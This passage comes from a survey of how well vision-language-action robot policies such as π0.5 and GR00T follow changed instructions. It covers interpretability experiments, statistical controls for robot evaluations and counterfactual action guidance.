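For π0.5, the instruction's tokens together had a contribution share of 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin and 9.7% on the physical robot. For GR00T N1.7, the shares were 18.5% to 23.4%, about 12% and 13.5%, respectively. Images or the robot's own state contributed more, and the researchers describe the instruction's contribution as weak.

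The share is a poor guide to how much the instruction matters. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success by about a third on LIBERO-Spatial and in RoboTwin's clean scenes, although the instruction's share was about 15 times larger on LIBERO. The measure also counts only what the action expert takes directly from the text positions. If the words have already changed the activations at the image positions, the measure attributes that influence to the image.

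The researchers also looked at which part of the picture the object's name attends to. When they changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention stayed on the tomato sauce, and π0.5 grasped it. This is a single example, and they do not claim that the attention caused the grasp.

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured attention from the action positions to the image on LIBERO-Long. When the instruction was to turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it, π0.5's attention moved from the stove to the pot as the robot worked. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy tracks the structure of the task. But a policy that performed the scene's usual task regardless of the instruction would presumably also attend to whatever the robot was about to handle, so the pattern doesn't show whether the choice of task came from the instruction or the scene.

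### Cutting connections between words, images and movement

In an attention knockout, researchers block some positions from drawing on others and then let the robot act. Shi and colleagues blocked the exchange between image and text while the network processed its inputs, and blocked the action positions from drawing on the text or the images while it generated the movement. The table gives π0.5's success rate in percent, over 200 episodes per suite.

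| Blocked connection | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Text to movement | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Image and text with each other | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Both of these | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
| Image to movement | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies on a concentrated route from image to movement, which limits the role of language. The Goal results support the first claim but not the second. A policy without usable text can reach only about 10% on Goal, yet π0.5 scored 96.5% without direct access to the text. The instruction could only have reached it through the image positions, which take in information from the words while the network processes its inputs. When Shi and colleagues blocked that exchange, success fell to 11.5%.

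So π0.5 can receive its instruction almost entirely through the image positions, and a small direct contribution from the text doesn't show that the words lack control. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* also found that blocking the direct route made no real difference when the objects were in their usual places.

With both text connections blocked, π0.5 should have about as much information as it does with an empty instruction. Its scores are within three points of those Fang and colleagues measured with no instruction, except on Object, where the blocked model scores about 11 points lower.

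On Long, π0.5 never succeeded when image and text couldn't exchange information, but blocking the direct route from the text as well raised its success to 71.5%. Removing more information can't make a task easier, so the 0% reflects a network disrupted by an unfamiliar mixture of signals. The 39.0% probably also overstates how much the words matter. Across the four suites, blocking all the text lowered success by an average of nearly 14 points, with almost all of the loss on Long. Blocking only the instruction's tokens lowered it by 1.3 points. The rest of the loss apparently came from blocking two tokens that don't describe the task, a marker that opens the text and a line break that closes it. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures under a knockout with the failures of an intact policy.

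OpenVLA, the older policy that OpenVLA-OFT builds on, gave a different result. Its normal success rate was between 58.0% and 75.5%. Removing the route from text to movement reduced this to zero on every suite, while removing the route from image to movement reduced it to between 1.0% and 44.0%. The order of its inputs may explain this. OpenVLA reads the image before the text, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the image positions never see the instruction. The positions that produce the movement have to get the instruction from the text positions, which have also gathered information from the image.

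OpenVLA's scores of zero are weak evidence of how much it uses the instruction itself, so they don't show that it follows instructions better. The blocked text included the fixed wording that surrounds every instruction, which was present in all of its training. OpenVLA also failed just as completely on suites where the picture is enough to identify the task.

### From grouping by object to grouping by scene

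Fine-tuning may make the requested object less prominent in the network's activations even if it doesn't erase it. *Encoded but Not in Control* compared π0.5's instruction activations before and after fine-tuning, using the same 60 combinations of scene and request. It plotted them with UMAP, which tends to place similar activations close together. Before fine-tuning, requests for the same object clustered together in every layer inspected. Afterwards, the activations still grouped by object in the first layer, but they grouped by scene in the middle layers and were more scattered in the last.

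They then put numbers on the shift, for GR00T N1.7 as well as π0.5. They approximated the activations as mixtures of 12 components shared by the two versions of the policy, and calculated how much of each component's variation the scene and the object explain separately:

U(scene) = R²(scene and object) − R²(object)

U(object) = R²(scene and object) − R²(scene)

R² is the fraction of the variation that a regression on those labels explains. In every analysed layer from the second on, every component had a larger scene term and a smaller object term after fine-tuning.

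In these layers, the representations of "pick up the milk" and "pick up the ketchup" in the same scene became more alike. One would expect this in a policy that keeps reaching for the scene's usual target, but the researchers rightly claim no causal link. They had no fine-tuned policy that follows such requests to compare with, and such a policy might show the same shift.

The shift may also be particular to some architectures. Shi and colleagues compared activations across training stages with centered kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of activations arrange the same examples in the same way:

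CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

In π0.5, the text representations changed most. In OpenVLA, they stayed largely intact, and the image and combined representations changed instead.

### Giving the network an instruction it never received

The strongest evidence that policies use the instruction comes from activation injection, where researchers record activations in one run and write them into another. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with an equally long string of filler words, so the robot had no task. They then edited the activations at the instruction's positions to resemble those that the real instruction produces. Depending on the policy, they either replaced the activations or added the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler.

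The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed the chosen task. SmolVLA ran on five LIBERO-Object tasks, and the other models ran on nine or ten LIBERO-Goal tasks.

| Input | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 93 | 92 | 96 | 91 | 100 |
| Filler | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Filler, edited towards the instruction | 91 | 88 | 56 | 93 | 27 |
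| Filler, random edit of the same size | 4 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Filler, edited towards another task | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five policies did the chosen task far more often with the right edit. Random edits did not have the same effect, so disturbing the network was not enough by itself. In π0.5, adding a single direction to the activations at layer 2 of its vision-language model (layers are numbered 0 to 17) made the policy do the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes. Edits at layers 9 and 13 had failed in a pilot, so the network seems to process the instruction in its early layers.

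OpenVLA-OFT is the exception, scoring 27% against 20% with the filler alone. But it scored 100% with the real instruction on a suite that cannot be solved without one, so the instruction must take effect somewhere in its network. Grant and colleagues tested only a few layers and ran only three episodes per task.

These edits come from runs with the real instruction in the same scene, and supply a task when the text names none. They do not show whether a stronger internal signal could override the policy's tendency to reach for the tomato sauce. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the edits against a competing instruction.

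Their conclusion from another injection, that visual context dominates, is less convincing. They recorded the activations of π0.5's whole vision-language model under the correct instruction and wrote them into episodes with an empty instruction. Success rose from 6% to 80% on LIBERO-Goal and from 22% to 70% on LIBERO-Object. But that model processes image and text together, so the recorded activations already contained the instruction, which was the only thing that could have identified the task on LIBERO-Goal.

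### Replaying a finished plan

Grant and colleagues also recorded activations in the action expert while π0.5 did one task, then wrote them into the same layers while the model faced a different scene and instruction. The robot's movement resembled the recorded task's more than the new one's in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. With random activations of the same size, the figure was 45.5%, about chance, although they still made the robot fail at most of its tasks.

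They repeated the experiment with a π0.5 policy on a physical arm that could put a plush toy in a bowl or stack blocks. When they injected the stacking activations, the robot went to stack blocks in all 26 trials in which the instruction named the toy. When they injected the toy activations and the instruction named the blocks, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 trials. Without injection, it never did the wrong task. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording, and with injection the robot went to the old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the policy holds a movement program tied to fixed coordinates, not to the visible object.

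The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the late layers hold a path to a place. It overwrote the activations in the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert. That left the camera almost no way to influence the movement, so the robot was bound to follow the recorded path wherever the object stood. The experiment doesn't show how the intact policy chose that place, and on the physical arm, the policy went to the moved object when nothing was overwritten.

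Other policies followed the injected plan less often, including SmolVLA (52.1% of episodes) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%). Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to the way its layers interleave the vision-language model with the action expert. But they also injected the plan into SmolVLA differently, replacing only one part of each layer's output because of how its code runs. This may explain some of the gap, so comparing policies on this measure is risky.

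### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features, in the hope that each feature means something recognisable:

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b

A top-k sparse autoencoder converts the network's activations h into feature values z, keeps only the k largest, and uses them to rebuild an approximation ĥ. Researchers can switch a feature off or amplify it and then let the robot continue. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these autoencoders, with k = 64, and labelled 79 concepts such as "open", "bowl" and "stove".

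Switching off a single feature did not affect success in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the policy. Grant and colleagues think each concept is spread over several features, which would fit this result, but the policies may also not have used some of the features.

The clearest result for the instruction itself comes from π0.5. When it was given filler text, a direction built from 32 features made it do the chosen task in 64 of 150 episodes. The direction taken from the full activations at the same layer did so in 74, so the features kept most of the part of the signal that chooses the task.

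Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the positions of the planned movement before rebuilding them with an autoencoder. The autoencoder still reproduced over 95% of the variation, but running the policy on the rebuilt activations cut its success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. The small part that was lost was essential to the robot. For any method that only reads activations, the share of variation a summary captures is therefore weak evidence that it captures what the policy needs.

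### Keeping the words and changing the picture

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on short movements in a single direction, with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". In each test they changed only the image, keeping the instruction and the robot's state the same. They measured how often the arm ended up on the correct side of its starting point, and the cosine similarity between its displacement and the demonstrated one (1 for the same direction, −1 for the opposite). Each row covers 100 cases.

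| Image given to the policy | Moved the right way | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The one recorded with this instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| Another from the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

A word like "upward" specifies the direction without a camera, so a policy that had firmly connected the word with the motion would have done much better. The 35% in the last row is clearly below the 50% expected by chance, so the conflicting image led the policy to move the arm the wrong way.

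The instruction may still have had some effect, because a policy that used only the image would have moved the right way in only about 2% of the conflicting cases. The robot's state could also account for part of the difference, because it still matched the original movement. Lin and colleagues tested one policy, and the image, state and instruction always agreed in its training data, so some of the errors probably occurred because the combination was unfamiliar.

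### At which steps the words matter

These measurements would be easier to interpret if researchers reported them for each step. *Encoded but Not in Control* cites a multilingual evaluation by Dong and colleagues (2026), *When Does Language Matter?*, as evidence that a policy's sensitivity to language depends on the step. The entropy argument gives a reason to expect this, since the picture soon shows which task is under way. Jang and colleagues' comparison of plans in GR00T is also consistent with this, because plans for different instructions had mostly converged by step 75.

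Grant and colleagues switched off autoencoder features in GR00T N1.5 during part of an episode, in tasks that the policy otherwise always completed. Switching them off early reduced success to 70.3%, almost the same as switching them off throughout (69.5%). When they were switched off in the middle or late part, success stayed at about 86%. Most of the damage therefore happens near the start, when the robot commits to a task. The features were not specific to language, though, so switching them off early may simply have disrupted the robot's approach to the object.

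The action lens averages over every plan in an episode, so its result can hide a brief but decisive use of the instruction. For example, a request for the milk could have changed the first plan a great deal and the later ones hardly at all. Blocking the text only during the first second or two, and in a separate test only after that, would show when a policy needs it.

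## Which controls and how many trials make a result trustworthy?

If a robot completes the new task in 3 of 10 attempts after an evaluator changes the instruction, the policy may be ignoring the instruction, but it may also be poor at the new task or unable to handle unfamiliar wording. With only ten attempts, the score could also easily have been 1 or 5. An evaluator can separate these explanations by adding control runs whose expected results differ under each one, with enough episodes to distinguish those differences from chance.

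### One starting state, several instructions

In a paired design, the policy runs every instruction from the same starting states with the same random seeds, so only the text differs. In a strict version described in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang and colleagues kept the objects, the fixtures and the policy's random numbers the same in every condition for each of 200 starting states. They also ran both episodes of a pair on the same graphics processor, presumably because small numerical differences can grow over an episode.

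Pairing also reveals changes that averages hide. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) disturbed each of 400 starting states from LIBERO's 40 tasks in six ways, such as moving the camera or paraphrasing the instruction, first one at a time and then all together. At medium severity, on 54 states, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under each disturbance alone but failed under the combination. On 55 others, it failed under at least one disturbance alone but succeeded under the combination. The net difference was 0.25 percentage points, although the outcome changed on 27% of the states. A paraphrase could likewise turn some successes into failures and as many failures into successes without changing the success rate, so evaluators should report both counts.

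Some changed outcomes will be noise. Sawada and Kasahara reran the three policies that use random numbers with new seeds, and the share of states whose outcome changed in each direction moved by at most 2.75 points. They take this as evidence that randomness doesn't explain the changes, but the shares would also stay steady if the changes were pure noise. A better check is to run the identical condition twice and count how often the outcome differs. This problem doesn't affect OpenVLA-OFT, which doesn't use random numbers.

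### What each control rules out

| Control | What it checks | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | Whether the policy works in this setup | The checkpoint or the software may be at fault |
| Paraphrase | Whether new wording alone upsets the policy | A low score on a new request may come from its wording |
| Requested task in the scene where the policy learned it | Whether the policy has the skill | The robot may have understood the request and been unable to do it |
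| Blank instruction | How often the robot does the requested task anyway | Some apparent obedience is habit |
| Same instruction with new random seeds | How much results move by chance | Small differences between conditions mean little |

One control is to run the policy with its original instructions instead of relying on its published score. Sawada and Kasahara measured LIBERO scores for seven released checkpoints, and six were within 1.9 points of the published scores. SmolVLA scored 76.35% against a published 87.3%, because its developers had trained the released version on an eighth of the data. An evaluator who compared SmolVLA's score on changed instructions with the published score would wrongly attribute about 11 points of the drop to the changed instructions.

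**Paraphrase.** PredVLA, a policy with only 0.68 million parameters, scored 79.3% on LIBERO with the usual instructions and close to zero when Sawada and Kasahara reworded them. If it failed at a different task requested in new words, we couldn't tell whether it was unable to switch tasks, because the wording alone could have caused the failure. An evaluator should paraphrase the changed request as well as the original, since a policy that ignores its text will pass any paraphrase of the original.

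**Skill.** Before attributing the failures in ManipScope to language, Li and colleagues checked whether their policies could do related training tasks. In six combinations of policy and scene, the policy succeeded at one of these tasks less than 30% of the time. Excluding those combinations lowered the share of starting states on which a policy followed every instruction from 3.9% to 3.1%, so missing skill explains little of the failure.

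They also changed the instruction in scenes taken straight from training, to check whether the new scenes had caused the problem. When told to pick up the blue block, five of six policies never moved it first in 100 runs, while π0.5 moved it first in 15 of 20. *RoboFollow* (2026) instead limits the effect of unfamiliar conditions by using simple objects, short interactions and kinds of movement that training covers.

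With no instruction, π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 LIBERO-Goal episodes. An evaluator who tested only one changed instruction, "put the bowl on the plate", could therefore record about 60% success from a policy that ignored the text. Jang and colleagues avoided this by rotating through the nine other tasks. The safer baseline is still how often the robot does the task when told to do another one.

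**Repeated seeds.** Jang and colleagues used repeated plans to set their gate's threshold, and the same plans measure chance variation, which they call the noise floor. Ten plans from each of 50 states gave 45 pairwise distances per state and 2,250 in total. The median distance, in units of the usual spread of the movements, was 0.127 for FastWAM and 1.549 for SmolVLA. A distance of 1.0 between the plans for two instructions would therefore be strong evidence of an effect in FastWAM but no evidence of one in SmolVLA.

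Results from whole episodes are noisy too. The completion rate of the researchers' GR00T version varied by 10.5 points between seeds, even with 200 episodes per run. A difference of a few points between two single runs of such a policy is therefore weak evidence that the instruction mattered.

### Testing a paired difference

With a swapped instruction, the researchers' GR00T version did the requested task from 184 of 200 states. With an empty instruction, it did the same task from 6. Sorting the states by both outcomes gives this table:

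| | Empty: did the task | Empty: did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Swapped: did the task** | 5 | 179 |
| **Swapped: did not** | 1 | 15 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the 180 states on which the two outcomes differ. If the instruction had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to favour either condition, like a coin toss. With b states favouring one condition and c favouring the other, *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the two-sided p-value as

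p = min(1, 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c)), summed over i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 179 against 1, p is 2 × (1 + 180) / 2¹⁸⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵². Jang and colleagues also report a case with only two changes. After one of the fine-tuning runs meant to teach the policy to hold still, two states changed towards holding still when the instruction was "do something" and none changed the other way, which gives p = 2 × 1/2² = 0.5.

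By the same formula, a paired test needs at least six changed states to reach the usual 5% threshold. If all the changes go in one direction, five give p = 0.063 and six give p = 0.031.

### Intervals for a single rate

Researchers often attach a margin of ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to a success rate p measured in n episodes. The formula fails when the count is zero, because the margin is then zero as well. The Wilson interval avoids this:

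(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

When p = 0, the upper end of the interval is z²/(n + z²). None of the 200 episodes with impossible requests ended with the researchers' version of GR00T holding still, so the interval runs from 0 to 3.84/203.84, or 1.9%. The table shows the interval, in percent, for different numbers of episodes.

| Observed rate | 10 episodes | 50 episodes | 100 episodes | 200 episodes |
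|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–28 | 0–7 | 0–4 | 0–2 |
| 20% | 6–51 | 11–33 | 13–29 | 15–26 |
| 60% | 31–83 | 46–72 | 50–69 | 53–67 |

A robot that stays still in all ten trials without an instruction could still move in more than a quarter of such trials over the long run.

### Episodes that belong together

The Wilson interval and McNemar's test both assume that episodes are independent. LIBERO stores its starting states in one file per task, and episodes from the same file tend to have similar outcomes. For example, with the original instructions, a policy that is bad at reaching the wine rack will do badly in all 20 episodes of that task.

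Jang and colleagues therefore used a cluster bootstrap. They drew ten task files at random with replacement, then drew starting states within each file, recomputed the rate and repeated this 10,000 times. FastWAM completed some task in 30.5% of episodes without an instruction. The bootstrap interval is 21.5% to 40.5%, while a Wilson interval for the same 61 of 200 episodes would be 25% to 37%. The bootstrap interval is 1.5 times as wide, so the 200 episodes are worth about as much as 90 independent ones. The usual approximation is

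effective episodes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of episodes per file and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 20, a correlation of about 0.07 is enough to shrink 200 episodes to 90.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that even the wider interval may be too narrow because it rests on only ten files. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) raises the same problem for factory simulations in which each job starts from the state the last one left. It recommends either treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or modelling the dependence, but warns that modelling can be unreliable with few runs.

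The swap result holds even under a pessimistic correction that counts each file as a single coin toss. Only 20 of GR00T's 200 states had the same outcome under both instructions, and only one favoured the empty instruction, so at least nine of the ten files must favour the swap. Nine out of nine would still give p = 0.004.

ManipScope reports a more fragile result for LingBot-VA, which followed every instruction on 17 of 100 starting states. Li and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 11% to 26%, but ten of the 17 came from a single scene with three coloured blocks. The policy followed every instruction on only seven of the 90 starting states in the other nine scenes. With a different choice of ten scenes, the score could easily fall outside that interval.

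### Ten trials on a physical robot

Tests on real robots are usually far smaller. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers on real-robot VLA policies from 2023 to 2025. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave confidence intervals or paired tests. *PhAIL* lists one paper with better practice, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which used 50 real and 200 simulated trials per condition.

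Suppose a robot does as asked in 2 of 10 trials with one instruction and 6 of 10 with another. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and an exact test that treats the trials as unpaired gives p = 0.17. Pairing the trials by starting state gives p = 0.125 at best, when four states change from failure to success and none change the other way.

Pooling many small tests adds less precision than the total number of trials suggests. Fang and colleagues tested a robot in eight scenes on a physical table, and it attempted the requested task in 104 of 160 trials, or 65%. If the trials were independent, the interval would be 57% to 72%. But the rate ranged from 25% to 95% between scenes, and treating the eight scene rates as the data gives an interval of 46% to 84%. The results still support the broad finding that a policy with a few demonstrations of each task often tries to do as asked, but the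 exact figure of 65% depends mostly on which eight scenes the researchers chose.

Studies run few trials mainly because trials take time. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports more than 800 episodes of 90 seconds each, which took over 20 hours but covered each task variant only once per policy. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task for claims about single tasks, which narrows the margin of error to about ten percentage points.

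Small differences are more expensive still. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. A paired design can reduce this. If δ is the difference between the two rates and d is the share of states on which the outcomes differ, the number of pairs needed is roughly

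n ≈ (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²))² / δ²

For a ten-point difference, this gives about 360 pairs if the outcomes from the same state are unrelated (d = 0.46), 155 if d is 0.2, and 76 if d is 0.1. Pairing therefore saves trials only when the starting state strongly affects the outcome. The saving matters most when comparing two wordings or two training methods, because swapping the instruction often has an effect much larger than ten points.

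Evaluators can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, if they use a test that allows for repeated checks. With a standard test, checking at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that allows for repeated checks and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods of the same kind. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to outcomes that are not simply success or failure.

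Simulation can replace some real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one such method saves up to a quarter of the real trials when real and simulated outcomes agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. The saving depends on the policy succeeding and failing on the same cases in simulation as in reality, so similar average success rates are not enough.

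### How far a result carries

Running more trials does not show that a result holds beyond the conditions the evaluator varied. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the evidence for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. Similarly, a claim about a training method needs several training runs. Jang and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning recipe three times and got policies that differed greatly in how well they held still.

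LIBERO is a narrow base for claims about robots in general. MINERVA, a policy with 0.54 million parameters, succeeded in 93.9% of LIBERO episodes in Sawada and Kasahara's tests, although, like the TurboVLA version with task codes, it receives a task number instead of free text. Most of the evidence also comes from policies fine-tuned on LIBERO's few scenes. Li and colleagues make a similar reservation about ManipScope, since the policies they tested had trained on block tasks in which they never needed the instruction to choose between objects. The failures are good evidence of what such training produces, but weaker evidence of what the same networks could learn from data in which the words matter.

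The result also depends on which alternative instructions are tested. Li and colleagues gave two policies changed instructions in LIBERO-Object scenes. When the choice was between the two positions where targets had stood in training, the policies did as asked in 99% to 100% of runs. With other positions, one policy did so in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none. An evaluator who tested only one kind of alternative would conclude either that the policies follow instructions almost perfectly or that they hardly follow them at all.

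Newer benchmarks vary the alternatives more systematically. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) introduces RoboTwin-IF, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots that allows several goals from the same starting state. The instructions in each of its "counterfactual minimal pairs" differ in only one respect, such as which arm should act, so a failure points to one part of the instruction.

*JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes 11 physical-robot tasks that reuse the same objects, containers and movements, so the image alone doesn't determine which task to do. It tests familiar conditions, new scenes and reworded instructions separately, which helps distinguish failures caused by the scene from failures caused by the wording. Object layouts change at random between trials, which discourages the policy from relying on memorised positions. However, an evaluator who wants paired trials has to rebuild each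 layout for every instruction.

### A minimal protocol for one scene

The scene needs at least three tasks that the robot can physically do. The policy's trainers demonstrated only task A in this scene, and the policy learned tasks B and C in other scenes. The evaluator fixes 20 starting states and checks that no task is already complete in any of them.

| Run | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Instructions A, B and C from each of the 20 states | 60 |
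| The same runs again with new random seeds | 60 |
| A paraphrase of each instruction from each state | 60 |
| A blank instruction from each state | 20 |
| B and C in the scenes where the policy learned them, 20 states each | 40 |
| Total | 240 |

At 90 seconds per episode, this takes six hours of robot time. An evaluator with only three hours can drop the paraphrases and the repeated seeds, but then won't know how much wording and chance contribute to the results.

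The main test compares, state by state, whether the robot did B when told B and when told A, and does the same for C. Making two comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so Holm's correction requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.025 and, if it is, the larger to be below 0.05. Seven states in which the robot did B only when told B, and none in which it did B only when told A, are enough to meet the stricter limit. If the robot does B half the time when told to and never otherwise, the chance of getting at least seven such states is 94% with 20 states and 17% with ten.

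The evaluator should decide on the tests and the number of episodes before starting, and then report:

- the exact text that reached the network, including what the software substituted for a blank instruction;
- a table of instructed and performed tasks, with a column for episodes in which the robot completed nothing;
- for B and C, the number of states that changed in each direction, the p-value, and an interval from resampling whole states with all their episodes;
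- how often two runs with the same state and text but different seeds ended differently;
- the success rates for B and C in their training scenes.

*MESA* (2026) summarizes results in one number, the language following rate S/(S + D), where S is the rate of completing the requested task and D is the rate of completing a different one. This number leaves out episodes in which the robot completed no task, so evaluators who use it should also report how many there were. When tests use a physical robot, a second person should check some of the scoring. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models*, people who had not run the tests checked the scoring of about 27% of the nearly 2,700 trials.

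An evaluator with time for more episodes should add new scenes before adding starting states to the first one. Results in Fang and colleagues' eight scenes differed by up to 70 points, which extra trials in a single scene would not have revealed.

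## Which changes make policies follow a changed instruction?

Researchers have tried to weaken the vision shortcut by correcting a trained policy's movements at run time, by adding or relabelling training data, and by changing the training objective. Run-time correction has the most evidence from swap tests. It makes robots go to the requested object more often, but in simulation they still fail most requests. On one physical robot, a second demonstration of each new task helped about as much as run-time correction.

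### Amplifying what the words change

Fang and colleagues call their method counterfactual action guidance. The policy plans its next stretch of movement with the instruction, and a text-free policy plans one from the same image without it. The robot then carries out a combination of the two plans:

a = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond)

a_cond is the plan with the instruction, a_uncond is the plan without it, and ω is the guidance scale. When ω is 1, the formula returns the policy's usual plan. When ω is above 1, the formula exaggerates the difference the instruction makes.

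Suppose, with invented numbers, that the familiar soup tin is to the left of the gripper and the requested milk carton is to the right. The text-free plan moves the gripper 2.0 cm left, and the plan with the instruction moves it 0.5 cm left. The instruction therefore shifts the movement 1.5 cm towards the milk, which is not enough to reverse it. Scaling that shift by ω = 1.5 gives −2.0 + 1.5 × 1.5 = +0.25 cm, so the gripper starts to move right. If the instruction had shifted the plan by only 0.1 cm, the same scale would give −1.85 cm, and only a scale above 20 would make the gripper move right.

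Guidance can therefore only amplify an effect that the instruction already has, even a mistaken one. For example, some policies go to where the requested object stood in training, and guidance would strengthen that tendency.

The idea comes from classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in image generation. In the notation of the first section, it samples from

P(action | image) × [P(action | image, text) / P(action | image)]^ω

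By Bayes' rule, the bracket is proportional to the text factor, so the exponent makes the text count ω times. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, the result is a bell curve centred exactly at the point given by Fang and colleagues' formula. But when a policy could reach either left or right, its distribution has several peaks, and the difference between two sampled plans may come from chance as well as from the instruction. Fang and colleagues describe their version as a heuristic.

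The text-free plan comes either from the same policy run without its text, which needs no extra training, or from a separate network trained on the same demonstrations without text. The table shows averages on LIBERO-CF, in percent of episodes, with no guidance, with training-free guidance and with guidance from a separate network.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed request | Completed training task |
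|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 / 5.8 / 11.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 | 78.6 / 76.3 / 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 / 31.9 / 37.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 10.4 | 45.0 / 27.6 / 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 / 40.5 / 46.3 | 13.2 / 16.8 / 21.7 | 60.9 / 43.5 / 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 / 39.7 / 41.0 | 13.8 / 19.5 / 17.1 | 39.3 / 42.6 / 31.1 |

Most of π0.5's gain from guidance came from choosing the right object more often. Among requests where it touched the right object, it completed 47% with guidance that used a separate network and 43% without guidance.

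Guidance is better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one. With a separate network, π0.5 completed the training task 24.7 points less often and the requested task only 8.5 points more often, so in many episodes the robot now completed neither. For π0, the training task fell by 19.2 points and the requested task rose by 0.8. A user would probably prefer a robot that fails to one that does the wrong job, but neither brings the milk. (Fang and colleagues write that training-free guidance reduced X-VLA's completion of training tasks. In their own table, the average rose.)

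They set the scale ω to 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for the others, after finding that larger values make the movements less accurate. They chose the values that worked best and don't mention tuning them on separate tasks, so the scores may be slightly too high.

Image generators usually get the predictions with and without text from one network, trained with the text randomly blanked. When Fang and colleagues did this with π0.5, completion of the requested task fell from 24.4% to 3.7% on CF-Spatial and from 15.8% to 2.7% on CF-Long, while completion of the training task rose to 86.5% and 71.3%. They conclude that blanking weakens the policy's dependence on language. The entropy argument gives one reason: in a scene with one task, each blanked example trains the network to do that task from the image alone, and the same weights also produce the plan with the instruction.

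### Guidance on a physical table

Fang and colleagues' eight physical tabletop scenes give a fuller picture because they include tests of the dominant task, for which the robot had 20 demonstrations. The results table gives counts for π0.5 without and with guidance from a separate network. The two less familiar requests have 20 trials per scene, and the dominant task has 10.

| Scene, with the dominant task first | Attempted the request | Completed the request | Completed the dominant task |
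|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Coke / Sprite / Fanta | 19 → 20 | 12 → 15 | 8 → 9 |
| Pick up the tape / mustard / Pringles | 14 → 20 | 5 → 10 | 10 → 9 |
| Pick up the middle / left / right cup | 5 → 7 | 4 → 7 | 9 → 10 |
| Pick up the corn can on the table / on the plate / in the bowl | 13 → 13 | 10 → 13 | 7 → 8 |
| Stack the cups / put the cup on the plate / in the basket | 17 → 19 | 4 → 13 | 5 → 7 |
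| Pick up the cup / Rubik's cube / basketball | 13 → 17 | 11 → 15 | 9 → 9 |
| Pour the Coke / Sprite / Fanta into the cup | 15 → 19 | 8 → 8 | 5 → 6 |
| Apple then banana on the tray / banana then apple / apple only | 8 → 14 | 7 → 11 | 9 → 8 |
| All scenes | 104 → 129 | 61 → 92 | 62 → 66 |

With guidance, the robot attempted the less familiar requests in 81% of trials, compared with 65% without it, and completed them in 58%, compared with 38%. Fang and colleagues' headline gains are smaller, at 9.4 and 17.2 points, because they include the dominant tasks and leave out the last two scenes. Completion rose in seven scenes and fell in none. If guidance had no effect, a result this one-sided would have a probability of 0.016. The robot completed the dominant tasks in 66 of 80 trials with guidance, compared with 62 without it. This is the only evidence of how guidance affects familiar tasks, since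 the simulated tests with guidance cover only changed instructions.

Here guidance also helped the robot complete the requests it attempted, raising the completion rate from 59% to 71%. Most of that difference comes from the scene with different destinations. Without guidance, the robot's tendency to do the familiar stacking task may have disrupted its movements even after it headed for the plate or the basket.

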